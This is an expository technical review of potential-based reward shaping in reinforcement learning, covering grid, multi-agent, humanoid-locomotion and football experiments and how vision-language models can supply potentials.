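In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured how often shaped agents run into a hazard while they learn. They pre-registered the study, fixing the conditions, measures and statistical tests before running it. They trained the agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, in two tasks on a 9-by-9 grid. In each task, the agent must get from one corner to the opposite one through the single opening in a barrier, which is a wall in the first task and a line of lava in the second. Stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. Reaching the goal earns a reward between 0.1 and 1, depending on how quickly the agent gets there, and an episode lasts at most 324 steps.

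The agent has no memory and sees only a 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 window of squares in front of it. The map changes every episode. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared agents without shaping to agents with one of two potentials, both of which rise from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. One potential uses the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other uses the length of the shortest path around walls and lava. They ran each condition ten times for 3 million steps, making 160 runs in total.

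Both potentials are negative, so stepping into lava gives the agent a bonus. When the agent is halfway to the goal by straight-line distance, this bonus is about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore predicted that shaping would increase deaths early in training.

The table shows the results for the lava task. The learning score is the area under the curve of success rate over training. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher for agents that learn sooner. Early deaths are the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

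| Added reward | View | Learning score | Final success | Early deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7×7 | 0.56 | 76% | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 7×7 | 0.45 | 61% | 53.3% |
| Straight-line potential, lower near lava | 7×7 | 0.47 | 64% | 56.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 7×7 | 0.84 | 93% | 28.9% |
| Bonus for progress, never repaid | 7×7 | 0.00 | 0% | 7.7% |
| None | 5×5 | 0.44 | 71% | 18.7% |
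| Straight-line potential | 5×5 | 0.45 | 71% | 58.2% |
| Shortest-path potential | 5×5 | 0.79 | 89% | 43.0% |

Deaths rose with both potentials, as predicted, but the crash bonus can't be the only cause. Both potentials give the same 0.5 bonus for stepping into lava halfway to the goal, yet the straight-line potential led to many more deaths. This is probably because it also rewards walking straight at the lava when the goal lies behind it, whereas the shortest-path potential leads the agent towards the opening.

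The shortest-path potential still gave the fastest learning, because the agents' main difficulty was finding the opening in the lava line, not staying alive, and this potential pointed them to the opening. Unshaped agents died in 61% of episodes during the first 50,000 steps, but after about 100,000 steps most of their failures were timeouts. In 88% of those timeouts, the agent never got past the lava line.

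The advantage over unshaped agents was barely statistically significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499) but clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). Agents trained with the straight-line potential did not learn detectably faster than unshaped agents with either view. The death rates are exploratory results that the pre-registered tests did not cover.

Lowering the potential on squares next to the lava, the obvious way to write "stay away from the hazard", made no detectable difference to learning, and deaths were slightly more common than with the plain straight-line potential. The only way through is an opening in the same row as the lava, so the lower potential also discourages agents from using it. It also increases the bonus for stepping from those squares into the lava.

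The one-way bonus rewarded each step that reduced the agent's straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for steps away from it. None of the 20 agents that received it, ten in each task, learned to reach the goal, and they moved in loops in almost every episode. Moving back and forth between two squares takes six actions, including turns, and could earn a discounted total of about 2, at least as much as reaching the goal. These agents also had the fewest early deaths in the lava task, so a low crash rate by itself doesn't show that an agent has learned to behave sensibly.

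In the task with a wall and the smaller view, three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned the task, although every unshaped agent learned it. This failure remains unexplained. Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected the small shaping reward that an agent receives for standing still when its potential is negative. The discounted shaping rewards still cancel out, but in the failed runs an episode that timed out collected more undiscounted reward (2.5 to 2.8) than one that reached the goal (2.1).

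To test this, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, which turned the reward for standing still into a penalty. Two of ten agents still never learned, and looping was no less common. The researchers suggest two other causes but did not test them. An agent with a small view may be unable to predict its shaped return, because the potential depends on its position on the whole map. The software also rescales rewards during training, which may distort the shaping.

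The study used one set of algorithm settings and two small tasks, with ten runs per condition. The potentials also use a map that the agent can't see, so the shortest-path potential may help partly because of that extra information rather than the shaping itself. The main limitation is that the hazard stays still, unlike another robot, which moves and learns.

### A factory with a specification

*SAT-MARL* was an early attempt to use reward shaping to train a group of agents to follow written requirements. In its simulated factory, a 5 by 5 grid of machines, up to eight agents each carry an item from the entrance to machines that can process it, and then to the exit. Most squares have room for only one agent, so they must coordinate.

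The specification gives the agents four rules besides finishing quickly. They should use only the machines their item needs, stay on the marked paths, avoid collisions and freeze when an emergency signal is on. Its potential adds up events since the start of the episode:

Collision avoidance can be written as a penalty term in the potential function, as in Φ(s) = 1.0 × tasks finished − 0.1 × steps taken − 0.2 × machines used − 0.1 × path violations − 0.4 × collisions − 1.0 × emergency violations.

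Agents gain nothing by breaking the first three rules, because an agent that tries to enter a full square stays where it is, and using the wrong machine leaves the item unchanged. Following these rules is part of doing the task competently. The emergency rule, however, conflicts with the task, because agents that ignore the signal finish sooner.

With four agents, the full set of penalties reduced violations without slowing the work. Small penalties were enough to stop agents from leaving the paths or using the wrong machines, but preventing collisions took a larger one. With eight agents, the penalties still reduced violations, but the agents took longer to finish. *SAT-MARL* also tested training agents on the basic task first and adding the other penalties later. With this approach, agents that learned independently finished almost as fast as those without the extra penalties and broke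 the rules almost as rarely as those that had the penalties from the start. It worked less well with two algorithms that train the agents jointly.

The last experiment had six agents and the emergency signal. Agents given all the penalties from the start obeyed the signal but did not finish their work within the 50-step limit. Agents that learned the task first finished their work and committed few violations of any kind.

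These results are weaker evidence for potential-based shaping than they appear. *SAT-MARL* has no separate base reward, so the change in potential is the agents' entire reward. In the first three experiments, the potential did not return to zero at the end of an episode. Since the collision count never goes down, an agent permanently lost 0.4 for each collision. The formula therefore worked as an ordinary set of rewards and penalties.

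For the emergency experiment, *SAT-MARL* set the final potential to zero and removed discounting to keep the theoretical guarantee. But with no base reward, the rewards in every episode add up to zero, so all policies are equally good, including those that ignore the signal. If the agents nevertheless learned to obey it, they probably responded to the penalties along the way and had not learned to expect the reward at the end that cancels them.

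### Plans that conflict

A designer may find it easier to write down a sensible sequence of steps than to score every state. Devlin and Kudenko, in *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, published in 2016, turn such a plan into a potential:

Φ(s) = ω × (number of the current step in the plan),

where ω sets the strength. An agent that leaves the plan keeps the potential of the last step it reached, so it isn't immediately punished for a detour. The potential returns to zero at the end of the episode.

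In the test, two agents collect six flags in a building with seven rooms and halls. Each agent's episode ends when it reaches the exit. Once both are there, each receives a reward of 100 for every flag the pair has collected. A planning program produced a joint plan, which assigned two flags to the first agent and four to the second. It also produced individual plans, which treated each agent as if it were alone and so had each one collect all six flags.

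Over 30 repetitions, pairs with the joint plan consistently learned to collect every flag and share the work. With individual plans, the first agent usually went straight to the exit and left the second to collect everything. The pair still collected all six flags but took longer, which lowered its discounted return. When the first agent did help, it collected flags from the end of the second agent's plan instead of following the start of its own. Even so, pairs with conflicting plans did better than those without shaping.

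Neither plan contained a rule about who should take a flag that both agents wanted, so the agents had to settle the conflict through learning, although the first agent might appear to an observer to be yielding. A potential that describes sensible behaviour for one agent alone leaves out the part of the norm that concerns other agents.

Devlin and Kudenko tried several remedies. Rewarding each agent only for its own flags made the first agent participate again, but the pair no longer collected all the flags. Each agent followed its plan for two or three flags and then left, because the next flag was often gone. Raising all the initial value estimates from 0 to 600, the highest possible reward, made the agents explore more. Some pairs with conflicting plans then learned to share the work as well as pairs with a joint plan, but learning took longer. With twelve flags, it took so long that they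 completed only one run.

Pairs of agents also learned faster when their plans overlapped less, with fewer flags in dispute and a later first conflict. But reducing the overlap requires knowing both plans, and individual planning was meant to avoid sharing that information.

Adding a third agent to the building with twelve flags made the problem easier for agents with individual plans. The new agent started in the middle, close to the flags that the other two had found hardest to divide. Most flags were now clearly closest to one agent, and the three usually learned to divide the work reasonably without a joint plan.

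## Which assumptions of the guarantee fail in real training?

Designers often leave the discount factor out of the shaping formula, revise the potential while the agent is learning, or reward actions when the theorem covers only states. Each of these can change the optimal policy. Even without these mistakes, a potential's influence on behaviour depends on settings outside the theorem, such as the learner's starting values.

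### A missing discount rewards agents for staying

If the learner discounts by γ but the designer uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward, that reward splits into two parts:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The bracketed term is the correct shaping reward, which does not change the optimal policy. The other term is an ordinary reward for being in s′, and no later shaping reward cancels it. In the corridor task, where γ is 0.9, this term gives the robot 0.1x for entering the waiting state, which is why giving way became optimal once x exceeded 10.

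With γ = 0.99, the extra reward per step is only 1% of the potential, but it accumulates. A robot that passes through a state with a potential of 10 gains an extra 0.1, while one that stays there forever gains 0.1 + 0.099 + … = 10, the whole potential. The error therefore matters little for a norm about a brief event, such as who enters a doorway first, and much more for one about a lasting condition, such as keeping a formation.

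Some researchers leave out the discount on purpose, as *SAT-MARL* did. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to run and found that discounting the shaping term could make learning unstable. They used a discount of 1 in the shaping formula and 0.99 in the learning algorithm, and acknowledged that this technically sacrifices policy invariance.

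The correct formula can confuse an agent by punishing it for a small improvement. Müller and Kudenko show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that when the potential is positive, it has to rise by more than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ for the shaping reward to be positive. In a 25 by 25 grid where the potential rises from 0 to 1 over the 48 steps to the goal, with γ = 0.95, each correct step raises the potential by about 0.021. Once the potential reaches about 0.4, that rise is too small, and every correct step until the last one before the goal has a negative shaping reward. Wrong steps have even lower shaping rewards, so the optimal policy is unaffected. But a learner whose estimates start at zero will rate the correct action below actions it hasn't tried. When the potential is negative, a small step backwards can earn a positive shaping reward.

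Müller and Kudenko keep the discount and avoid this by making the potential grow exponentially with the original score. With their base of 32, any step that raises the original score by more than about 0.015 earns a positive shaping reward, anywhere in the grid.

### Potentials that change during training

Ng and colleagues' proof assumes a fixed potential, but a designer may want a *dynamic potential*, one that changes as people or programs learn more about the task. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee survives if the shaping reward is

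F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s),

where Φₖ is the version of the potential in use when the agent arrived in s, and Φₖ₊₁ is the version in use when it arrives in s′. On arrival in s′, the agent gains γΦₖ₊₁(s′). On the next step it loses Φₖ₊₁(s′), which discounting makes equal to the earlier gain. The sum telescopes as before and leaves −Φ₀(s₀), provided that the potentials are bounded and are zero where an episode ends. The argument applies to each agent's return separately, so it covers Nash equilibria too. Some researchers had believed that the potential must settle before the agent can, and the proof shows that it need not.

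The program has to store the potential each state had when the agent entered it, and deduct that same value when the agent leaves. Suppose a robot enters a doorway with a potential of 5, and the designer raises the doorway's potential to 8 before the robot leaves. With γ = 0.9, the robot gains 4.5 on entering. If the program deducts the original 5 when the robot leaves, the discounted loss is also 4.5, and the two cancel. If it deducts 8 instead, the discounted loss is 7.2, so the robot loses 2.7 overall by entering a state that the designer has just rated more highly.

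Shaping a tabular Q-learner with a fixed potential is equivalent to choosing its initial Q-values. Devlin and Kudenko proved that this equivalence fails for a dynamic potential, because initial Q-values cannot reflect later changes to the potential. Each change alters what the agents try next, so it can also alter which equilibrium a group of agents reaches.

Many algorithms, including deep Q-learning, keep past moves in a *replay buffer* and learn from them repeatedly. Revising the potentials also makes the shaping rewards in this buffer out of date. Bahrpeyma analyses the ways of handling these outdated rewards. The table below uses a discount factor of 0.9 and a stored move from a state with a potential of 2 to one with a potential of 8. A revision has since doubled both potentials.

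| What the program does | Shaping reward | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original reward | 0.9 × 8 − 2 = 5.2 | Rewards cancel over the original episode, but the critic learns from a mixture of old and new potentials |
| Recomputes both terms | 0.9 × 16 − 4 = 10.4 | Equivalent to a fixed potential until the next revision |
| Recomputes only the arrival term | 0.9 × 16 − 2 = 12.4 | Rewards no longer cancel, so the optimal policy can change |

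In the last case, the agent gains 14.4 when it enters the second state but loses only 7.2 when it leaves. Bahrpeyma suggests revising the potential only at intervals and emptying the buffer each time, although this wastes data. He found no controlled study that compares the options. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on the 2012 theorem for a potential that it revises throughout training. According to Bahrpeyma, the method also recomputes the stored rewards, but it is unclear from the published description whether it recomputes one term or both. The 2012 theorem covers neither procedure. Algorithms such as PPO don't use a replay buffer, but their critics must still adapt to a changing reward.

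The guarantee may also fail if the potential depends on the learner's own value estimates or policy. Bahrpeyma argues that it then applies only to a larger process that includes the learner's internal workings, so it doesn't establish that the original task's optimal policies are preserved. For example, a potential for yielding might fade as the robot yields more reliably. The reward for a given move would then depend on the robot's training history, so there would be no single shaped task to compare with the original. The guarantee still allows a potential that follows a timetable, or one that depends on a record such as how often the agent has visited each state, if that record counts as part of the state.

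### Norms about actions

Many norms concern actions, such as signalling before a turn or braking when somebody steps into the road. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan therefore let the potential depend on the action as well as the state, so the shaping reward is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. Shaping then lowers each action's value by Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions, so the learner must add it back before comparing them, as Forbes and colleagues explain. If waiting in the corridor has a potential of 3 and no other action has one, the shaped values are 6 for waiting and 10 for brushing past. Adding the 3 back restores waiting's true value of 9.

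Even in this form, advice is hard to write as a potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues give the example of an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the first state leads to the second and there is no discounting, an agent that follows the advice in both states receives a shaping reward of 1 − 1 = 0 for the first action, so the shaping reward does not encourage that action.

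Their solution was to let the expert write an ordinary reward R† and have the program find the potential. A second value function Φ learns from −R† while the agent learns the task, until on average

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′).

Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a), so the shaping reward equals the expert's reward on average. On the pole-balancing task, agents trained this way balanced the pole reliably after about 30 episodes and outperformed agents given the same advice as a plain bonus. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that if Φ started at zero, the agent would not need to add anything back and the optimal policy would be preserved.

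Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) that this claim is wrong. The potential at the time of each choice remains after the cancellation, and it is guaranteed to be zero only for the agent's first choice.

Suppose an expert gives the robot a reward of 2 for waiting in the corridor. Φ for waiting settles at −2, so the robot receives a shaping reward of 2 for waiting, and no later shaping reward cancels it. Giving way now has a return of 11 and brushing past has a return of 10, the same as with a plain bonus of 2. The scheme was designed to reproduce the expert's reward, and an arbitrary reward can change which policy is optimal.

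Behboudian and colleagues tested the scheme in a grid of four squares with an expert who rewarded moves away from the goal. Averaged over 50 runs, the agents did not converge to the optimal policy, and more exploration did not help. The flaw had not appeared in the 2015 experiments because they used only helpful advice. When the agents added the current Φ back before choosing an action, they found the optimal policy despite the bad advice. But with good advice, these corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice. Good advice makes Φ increasingly negative during training, so the correction for an advised action can outweigh the shaping reward the agent received for it earlier.

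Policy invariant explicit shaping, the fix proposed by Behboudian and colleagues, leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns Q from the base reward and Φ from the advice, and chooses the action with the highest Q − ξΦ, where ξ falls steadily from 1 to 0. Once the corridor robot has learned the correct values, waiting scores 9 + 2ξ and brushing past scores 10. The robot therefore gives way only while ξ is above 0.5, so the designer's schedule for ξ determines when it stops following the norm. The method withstood bad advice in the four-square grid and sped up learning with good advice in a larger grid and in pole balancing. However, Behboudian and colleagues chose the schedule to suit the advice, which a designer can't do in advance without knowing how good the advice is. In the four-square grid, they phased out bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50.

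### What happens once the critic has learned the potential

When every condition of the theorem holds, a potential can influence an agent only while the agent's estimates are wrong. This is easiest to see in algorithms such as PPO, which adjust the policy using a critic. If V(s) is the critic's estimate for state s, the basic learning signal after each action is the error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

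A positive error makes the action more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. With shaping, the correct estimate for each state is V − Φ. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that if the critic has learned this, the error becomes

δ′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = δ.

Every Φ cancels, so the policy gets the same updates as it would without shaping. This parallels Wiewiora's result for tabular Q-learning.

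In the corridor with a potential of 12 on waiting, let c be the share of the potential that the critic has learned. Its value estimates are 10 for the start and 10 − 12c for the waiting state. The error for starting to wait is then 10.8 + 0.9(10 − 12c) − 10 = 9.8 − 10.8c. The error is positive, and the robot learns to wait more often, until the critic has learned about 91% of the potential. When c reaches 1, the error is −1, as it is without shaping.

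PPO usually adds later errors to the first one, multiplying them by γλ for each step of delay, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Both the lava study and the humanoid study set λ to 0.95. If the critic's estimates all start at zero, the first error is 10.8 for starting to wait and 10 for brushing past, which favours waiting. But one step later, the robot that waited receives 10 − 12 = −2. PPO multiplies this by 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, which reduces the total for waiting to about 9.1. The robot therefore learns to favour brushing past from the beginning, and the potential would have to exceed about 32 to prevent this. A Q-learner with the same potential of 12 gave way 15 times before it stopped.

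The critic may also never learn the potential fully, for instance if the potential depends on a map that the agent can't see, as in the lava study. Shaping can then keep affecting the policy. *SUAF* (2026) proves a related result for estimating, from a limited set of features, how much better one action is than another. Shaping leaves the exact differences between actions unchanged, but it can make the estimates better or worse, depending on the potential. The policy's own value function is the potential that removes the error altogether, but the designer would have to compute it first.

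Training software can also interfere with the guarantee. Many programs add the shaping reward to the base reward and then rescale the sum during training according to how much it varies, so a large potential shrinks the base reward that the learner sees. Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the base and shaping rewards separately. Separately from rescaling, each revision of a dynamic potential gives the critic something new to learn, which renews the potential's influence.

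### Starting values, offset and scale

Even the best possible potential can fail if it doesn't suit the learner's starting values. In one experiment, Müller and Kudenko used the optimal value function as the potential in a 25 by 25 grid, so correct moves had a shaped reward of 0 and wrong moves had a negative one. A Q-learner whose estimates started at 0 soon learned the task, but learners that started at 1 or −1 had not learned it after 100,000 steps. When estimates start at 1, every action at first returns less than its estimate, so the learner has to try them all, possibly many times. When they start at −1, a wrong move can look better than a correct one that the learner hasn't tried yet.

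Trying an action for the first time raises its estimate above the starting value Q₀ only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. A designer can correct a mismatch between the shaped reward and this threshold by adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. A constant of b/(γ − 1) raises the shaping reward by b on every step except the last. Müller and Kudenko recommend b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where r is the usual reward per step. If r is −1, Q₀ is 0 and γ is 0.95, then b is 1 and the constant is −20.

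The agent then receives an extra 20 on the last step, no matter how the episode ends. In a grid task with these settings, this was the only constant tested with which any runs reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. But some runs got stuck because the agent kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time.

The same correction helped in one standard task and hurt in another. In Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, reaching the top ends the episode, and b = 1 gave the best results. In pole balancing, an episode ends early when the pole falls, and performance was close to zero with every positive b that Müller and Kudenko tested. With γ = 0.99, setting b = 1 gives the agent an extra reward of 100 for dropping the pole.

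A designer cannot make a norm stronger simply by scaling up the potential. Müller and Kudenko show that the potential must stay between 0 and 1 in a task where reaching the goal earns 1, everything else earns 0 and the value estimates start at 0. A potential above 1 makes the shaped reward for the final step to the goal negative, and a potential below 0 makes the shaped reward positive for any step that ends the episode without reaching the goal.

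### Running robots

In their humanoid study, Jeon and colleagues found that the scale of a potential can matter much less than the scale of an ordinary bonus. They rewarded the robot for running and turning at the commanded speeds, and penalised it for faults such as jerky movements and falls. They then added three posture rewards, for keeping the body upright, keeping it 0.60 metres above the ground, and keeping the legs straight and symmetrical. They compared three groups of ten training runs each. One group received the posture rewards as ordinary rewards, another received them as potentials, and the third had no posture rewards.

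The potentials sped up learning only slightly, but they made the results more consistent. The variance between runs was 0.95, compared with 1.9 for ordinary posture rewards and 2.0 for none. The potentials also gave far steadier results when the weight of each posture reward varied from a tenth to ten times its normal value. With large ordinary rewards, the robot concentrated on its posture and ran worse.

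Robots trained without posture rewards ran with their legs turned inwards and often failed in fast turns. Both ordinary and potential-based shaping corrected this. With ordinary shaping, the robot's average height while running was 0.596 metres, close to the target, compared with 0.639 metres with potential-based shaping. The potential helped correct the leg position, which made the robot run badly, but it did not hold the robot to the target height, which the task didn't require.

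Because the team left out the discount, their potentials also acted as very weak posture rewards. The leftover term has a weight of 0.01, while the ordinary posture rewards have weights between 1 and 5. This may be part of why changing the potentials' weights had so little effect.

Later work on walking robots has had mixed results with potentials. *MAPL* (2026), which learns a reward from preferences about several aspects of movement, found that using differences in potential substantially improved its learning speed and final performance on four locomotion tasks. But when the same technique was applied to two other methods, including one with rewards written by a language model, training often became unstable or stopped improving early. *MAPL* suggests that the rewards in those two methods were poorly structured to begin with.

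*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) replaced the 20 or more reward terms often used in humanoid training with a small set of ordinary rewards and penalties. The penalties increased as the robot learned to stay up longer. This worked on two robot models with three learning algorithms. Unlike the advice in Behboudian and colleagues' method, which fades to nothing, these penalties grow and then remain as part of the final task, so the finished policy is still trained to limit them.

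### Checking whether a norm will last

How long an agent follows a norm that lowers its base reward can therefore depend on seemingly unrelated details, such as the agent's learning algorithm. Departing from the shaping formula can even make following the norm optimal.

A designer can check for such a departure by summing the shaping rewards in each episode, discounted with the learner's γ. If the guarantee applies, this sum is −Φ(s₀) in every completed episode, whatever the agent did. If the sum is higher in episodes where the robot gives way than in others with the same start, the shaping has changed the task and is rewarding the norm directly. If the sums are equal and the robot still gives way, either giving way does not lower its return or it has not finished learning, in which case further training could remove the behaviour.

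## Can vision-language models supply common sense as a potential function?

Vision-language models can supply a potential that helps agents learn a task, but there is much less evidence that such a potential makes their behaviour agree with human common sense. Researchers have mostly used these models to estimate progress towards a goal, and the main study of common sense reports no human judgements of its results.

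### Turning a football match into a score

Ma and colleagues call their method V-GEPF, short for vision-based generic potential function. The designer writes a sentence instead of a formula, and a model scores how well the current state of the match fits the sentence.

At each step, the program draws the match as a diagram of the pitch. Blue circles show the attacking team, red circles the defending team and a black circle the ball. Lines join players with the same role, such as the defenders, and an outline around each team's outfield players shows how much of the pitch they cover.

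The program then gives the diagram and a sentence, such as "The blue team is performing a coordinated attack", to CLIP, a vision-language model from 2021. CLIP turns the diagram and the sentence into two lists of numbers of equal length. Its training on captioned pictures makes the two lists point in similar directions when the picture and the words match. The potential is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

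The shaping reward is the usual γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), multiplied by a weight ρ, with the potential set to zero at the end of the match. In the main experiments, γ was 0.995 and ρ was 0.5. If a pass raises the potential from 0.24 to 0.26, the team receives 0.5 × (0.995 × 0.26 − 0.24), or about 0.009, compared with 1 for a goal.

One sentence cannot describe a whole football match, so Ma and colleagues wrote seven. The sentences describe having the advantage, getting the ball near the opponent's goal, keeping a formation of three parallel, well-spaced lines, dribbling, attacking, defending and passing. Every 50 epochs, or rounds of training, a larger model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V, chooses which sentence to use next. It receives a video of the latest match, records of shots and wins, and the recent scores for the current sentence. In the run they analysed, the model chose attack, defend, dribble, attack,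 formation and dribble, in that order.

In a published example of these records, the normalised score for the attack sentence rose from 0 to about 0.25 over 50 epochs, with most of the rise complete by the 23rd. At that point the team was taking fewer than one shot every ten matches and had not won any. By the end it averaged about one shot per match and still almost never won. The CLIP score may therefore have depended more on where the players stood than on whether they were attacking effectively.

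The diagram also limits what CLIP can judge, because it shows positions at one instant, while dribbling and passing happen over time. A diagram of a pass on its way to a teammate can look like a diagram of a loose ball. The larger model sees video, but it only chooses the sentence and does not score the play. Ma and colleagues do not report checking CLIP's scores against people's judgements of the same diagrams.

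### The football experiments

The main tests used eleven-a-side matches in Google Research Football, a simulator. The learning algorithm controlled all eleven players on one team, each with 19 possible actions. A built-in script controlled the opponents at an easy or a hard setting. The base reward came only from goals, and a match could last up to 3,000 steps. Training lasted 300 epochs, or about 28 million steps.

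Ma and colleagues added their potential to MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, and compared the result with three algorithms without shaping: MAPPO itself; IPPO, in which each player learns independently; and HAPPO, in which players update their policies one after another.

MAPPO also received a potential based on real football, called *expected threat*. It divides the pitch into 21 by 15 blocks and uses data from the 2018 World Cup to estimate how likely a team is to score when it has the ball in each block. Suppose players in one block shoot 20% of the time and score from 10% of those shots. The other 80% of the time, they pass to blocks with an average threat of 0.05. The block's threat is then 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.06.

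The paper plots win rates as curves but doesn't give the numbers in its text. Against the easy opponents, V-GEPF finished with the highest win rate, but MAPPO, HAPPO and the expected-threat version learned faster. Against the hard opponents, those three stopped improving after about 15 million steps, and V-GEPF finished well above them. Ma and colleagues found that the teams trained with the other methods had settled on a crude tactic where one player dribbled towards goal while the rest ran to the sideline or gathered in a corner.

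Expected threat depends only on where the ball is, so it gives the ten players without the ball no direct guidance on where to stand. The diagrams include their positions, which may explain why V-GEPF did better. But the two methods also had different weights (0.02 for expected threat and 0.5 for V-GEPF), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of including those positions.

Ma and colleagues compared styles of play by measuring total passes, pass success rate, total shots, shot success rate, possession and goals. V-GEPF scored higher than MAPPO on all six. They conclude that its play agrees better with human understanding of football, but a team that is just better at football would also tend to score higher on these measures. None of the six covers formation, spacing or supporting runs, although faults in these motivated the work. The evidence on them is one attacking move, which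 the researchers selected and described themselves. The goalkeeper plays a long pass to the right back, who passes to a midfielder running into space, and a short pass then sets up a goal.

Ma and colleagues report no human ratings and do not state how many random seeds, or independent starting points, they used for the eleven-a-side results. In an additional test, the algorithm controlled four players in a counterattack, and V-GEPF again won more often than MAPPO. All the curves in that test came from a single seed, which they say they used to control for randomness. Using one seed gives every method the same random start, but it cannot show whether the ranking would hold with a different seed.

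### Does V-GEPF keep the optimum and change the style?

Ma and colleagues also trained teams with one sentence throughout, and each sentence produced a different style. The attack sentence led to many shots and a high success rate. The dribbling sentence led to many successful passes, which they attribute to passing being a good way to avoid losing the ball. Letting the larger model change the sentence during training produced a more balanced style.

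These differences show that the potential influenced what the teams learned, but the guarantee doesn't explain them, because the game has the same equilibria whichever sentence is used. If all the teams had learned to play as well as possible, several quite different styles would have to be equally good. More likely, each sentence steered its team towards certain tactics, and training ended or stopped making progress before the team found better ones.

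The weight ρ provides a clearer test, because multiplying a potential by a constant gives another potential and so leaves the best policies unchanged. Yet when Ma and colleagues tried weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 against the hard opponents, the final win rate was highest with 0.5, so the teams with the other weights had not reached the best policy. They may not have reached an equilibrium at all, or they may have settled on a worse one.

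Ma and colleagues attribute the low win rate at a weight of 1 to the shaping reward overwhelming the reward for goals. This can happen in the signals that drive learning, but not in the returns, because shaping adds −ρΦ(s₀) over a whole match however the team plays. Goals are rare, and with a discount factor of 0.995, a goal 1,000 steps away adds less than 0.01 to the return. The pass in the earlier example earned about as much immediately. A potential can therefore have a large effect on early learning.

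V-GEPF most clearly improved competence. According to Ma and colleagues, teams trained without reward shaping were stuck with a poor tactic in the hard matches, and V-GEPF helped its team find one that won more often. The experiments do not show that V-GEPF can sustain a human style of play that wins less often.

### What the proof establishes

The first part of Ma and colleagues' proof is the standard telescoping sum, which is enough to preserve the Nash equilibria.

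The proof then argues that if the unshaped critic starts with estimates V₀(s) and the shaped critic starts with V₀(s) − Φ(s), the two critics make identical updates throughout training.

That assumption removes the effect the method needs. Suppose V₀ is zero everywhere, the potential rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and no goal is scored. A shaped critic that also starts at zero has an error of 0.995 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.0985, which encourages the action. A critic that starts at −Φ has an error of

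0.0985 + 0.995 × (−0.3) − (−0.2) = 0.

The players would then learn exactly as they would without shaping, as happens when a critic has fully learned the potential. V-GEPF can influence play only because a real critic does not start with the potential built in. The guarantee still holds, because the telescoping sum proves it, but the learner in this argument would gain nothing from the sentences.

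Changing the sentence every 50 epochs does not by itself break the guarantee, which allows a potential to change during training. However, the larger model chooses each sentence partly based on the team's results, so Bahrpeyma's caution about potentials that depend on the learner applies to the training process as a whole.

### Learning a potential from comparisons

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko warn that rewards based on the similarity between a picture and a sentence tend to be noisy and often fit the intended task poorly. They cite a comparison by Klissarov and colleagues in which learning a reward from a model's preferences worked better than using such similarities. Müller and Kudenko's method, VLM-PBRS, uses preferences to build a potential.

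The program picks two images from the robot's experience and gives them to a vision-language model with a short goal, such as "Open a drawer". The model describes what the images have in common and how they differ, then answers which is closer to the goal, or that there is no difference. A neural network learns to give each image a score r that accounts for the answers. It assumes that the model prefers image i to image j with probability

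e^rᵢ / (e^rᵢ + e^rⱼ).

An image with a score of 2 should therefore win against an image with a score of 0 about 88% of the time. The program converts each score to a potential between 0 and 0.9, so these two images have potentials of about 0.79 and 0.45. The upper limit keeps the reward for reaching the goal positive after shaping. The program requests 20 new comparisons every 4,000 steps and updates the potential as the robot reaches new situations.

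Müller and Kudenko tested the method on seven simulated robot-arm tasks, with five training runs per task. They used models small enough to run on a single graphics card, one with 16 billion parameters for four simple table-top tasks and one with 8 billion for three tasks in a cluttered kitchen. The table compares using the model's answers as a potential with adding them directly to the reward, as in the earlier method RL-VLM-F. Always choosing the first image would be correct 49.5% of the time.

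| Task | Correct answers | Used as a potential | Used as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | Faster learning | Faster learning |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | Faster learning | Interfered with learning |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | Faster learning | Interfered with learning |
| Press a button | 59.4% | Faster learning | Interfered with learning |
| Open a window | 54.7% | Faster learning | Faster learning |
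| Open a door | 48.5% | Slightly faster | Worse than no added reward |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly faster | Worse than no added reward |

On the button task, the learned potential outperformed a detailed reward written by people with access to the exact positions of the objects. Although the kitchen tasks had the most accurate answers, the robot learned them more slowly and less reliably than the button and window tasks because they involve more complex movements.

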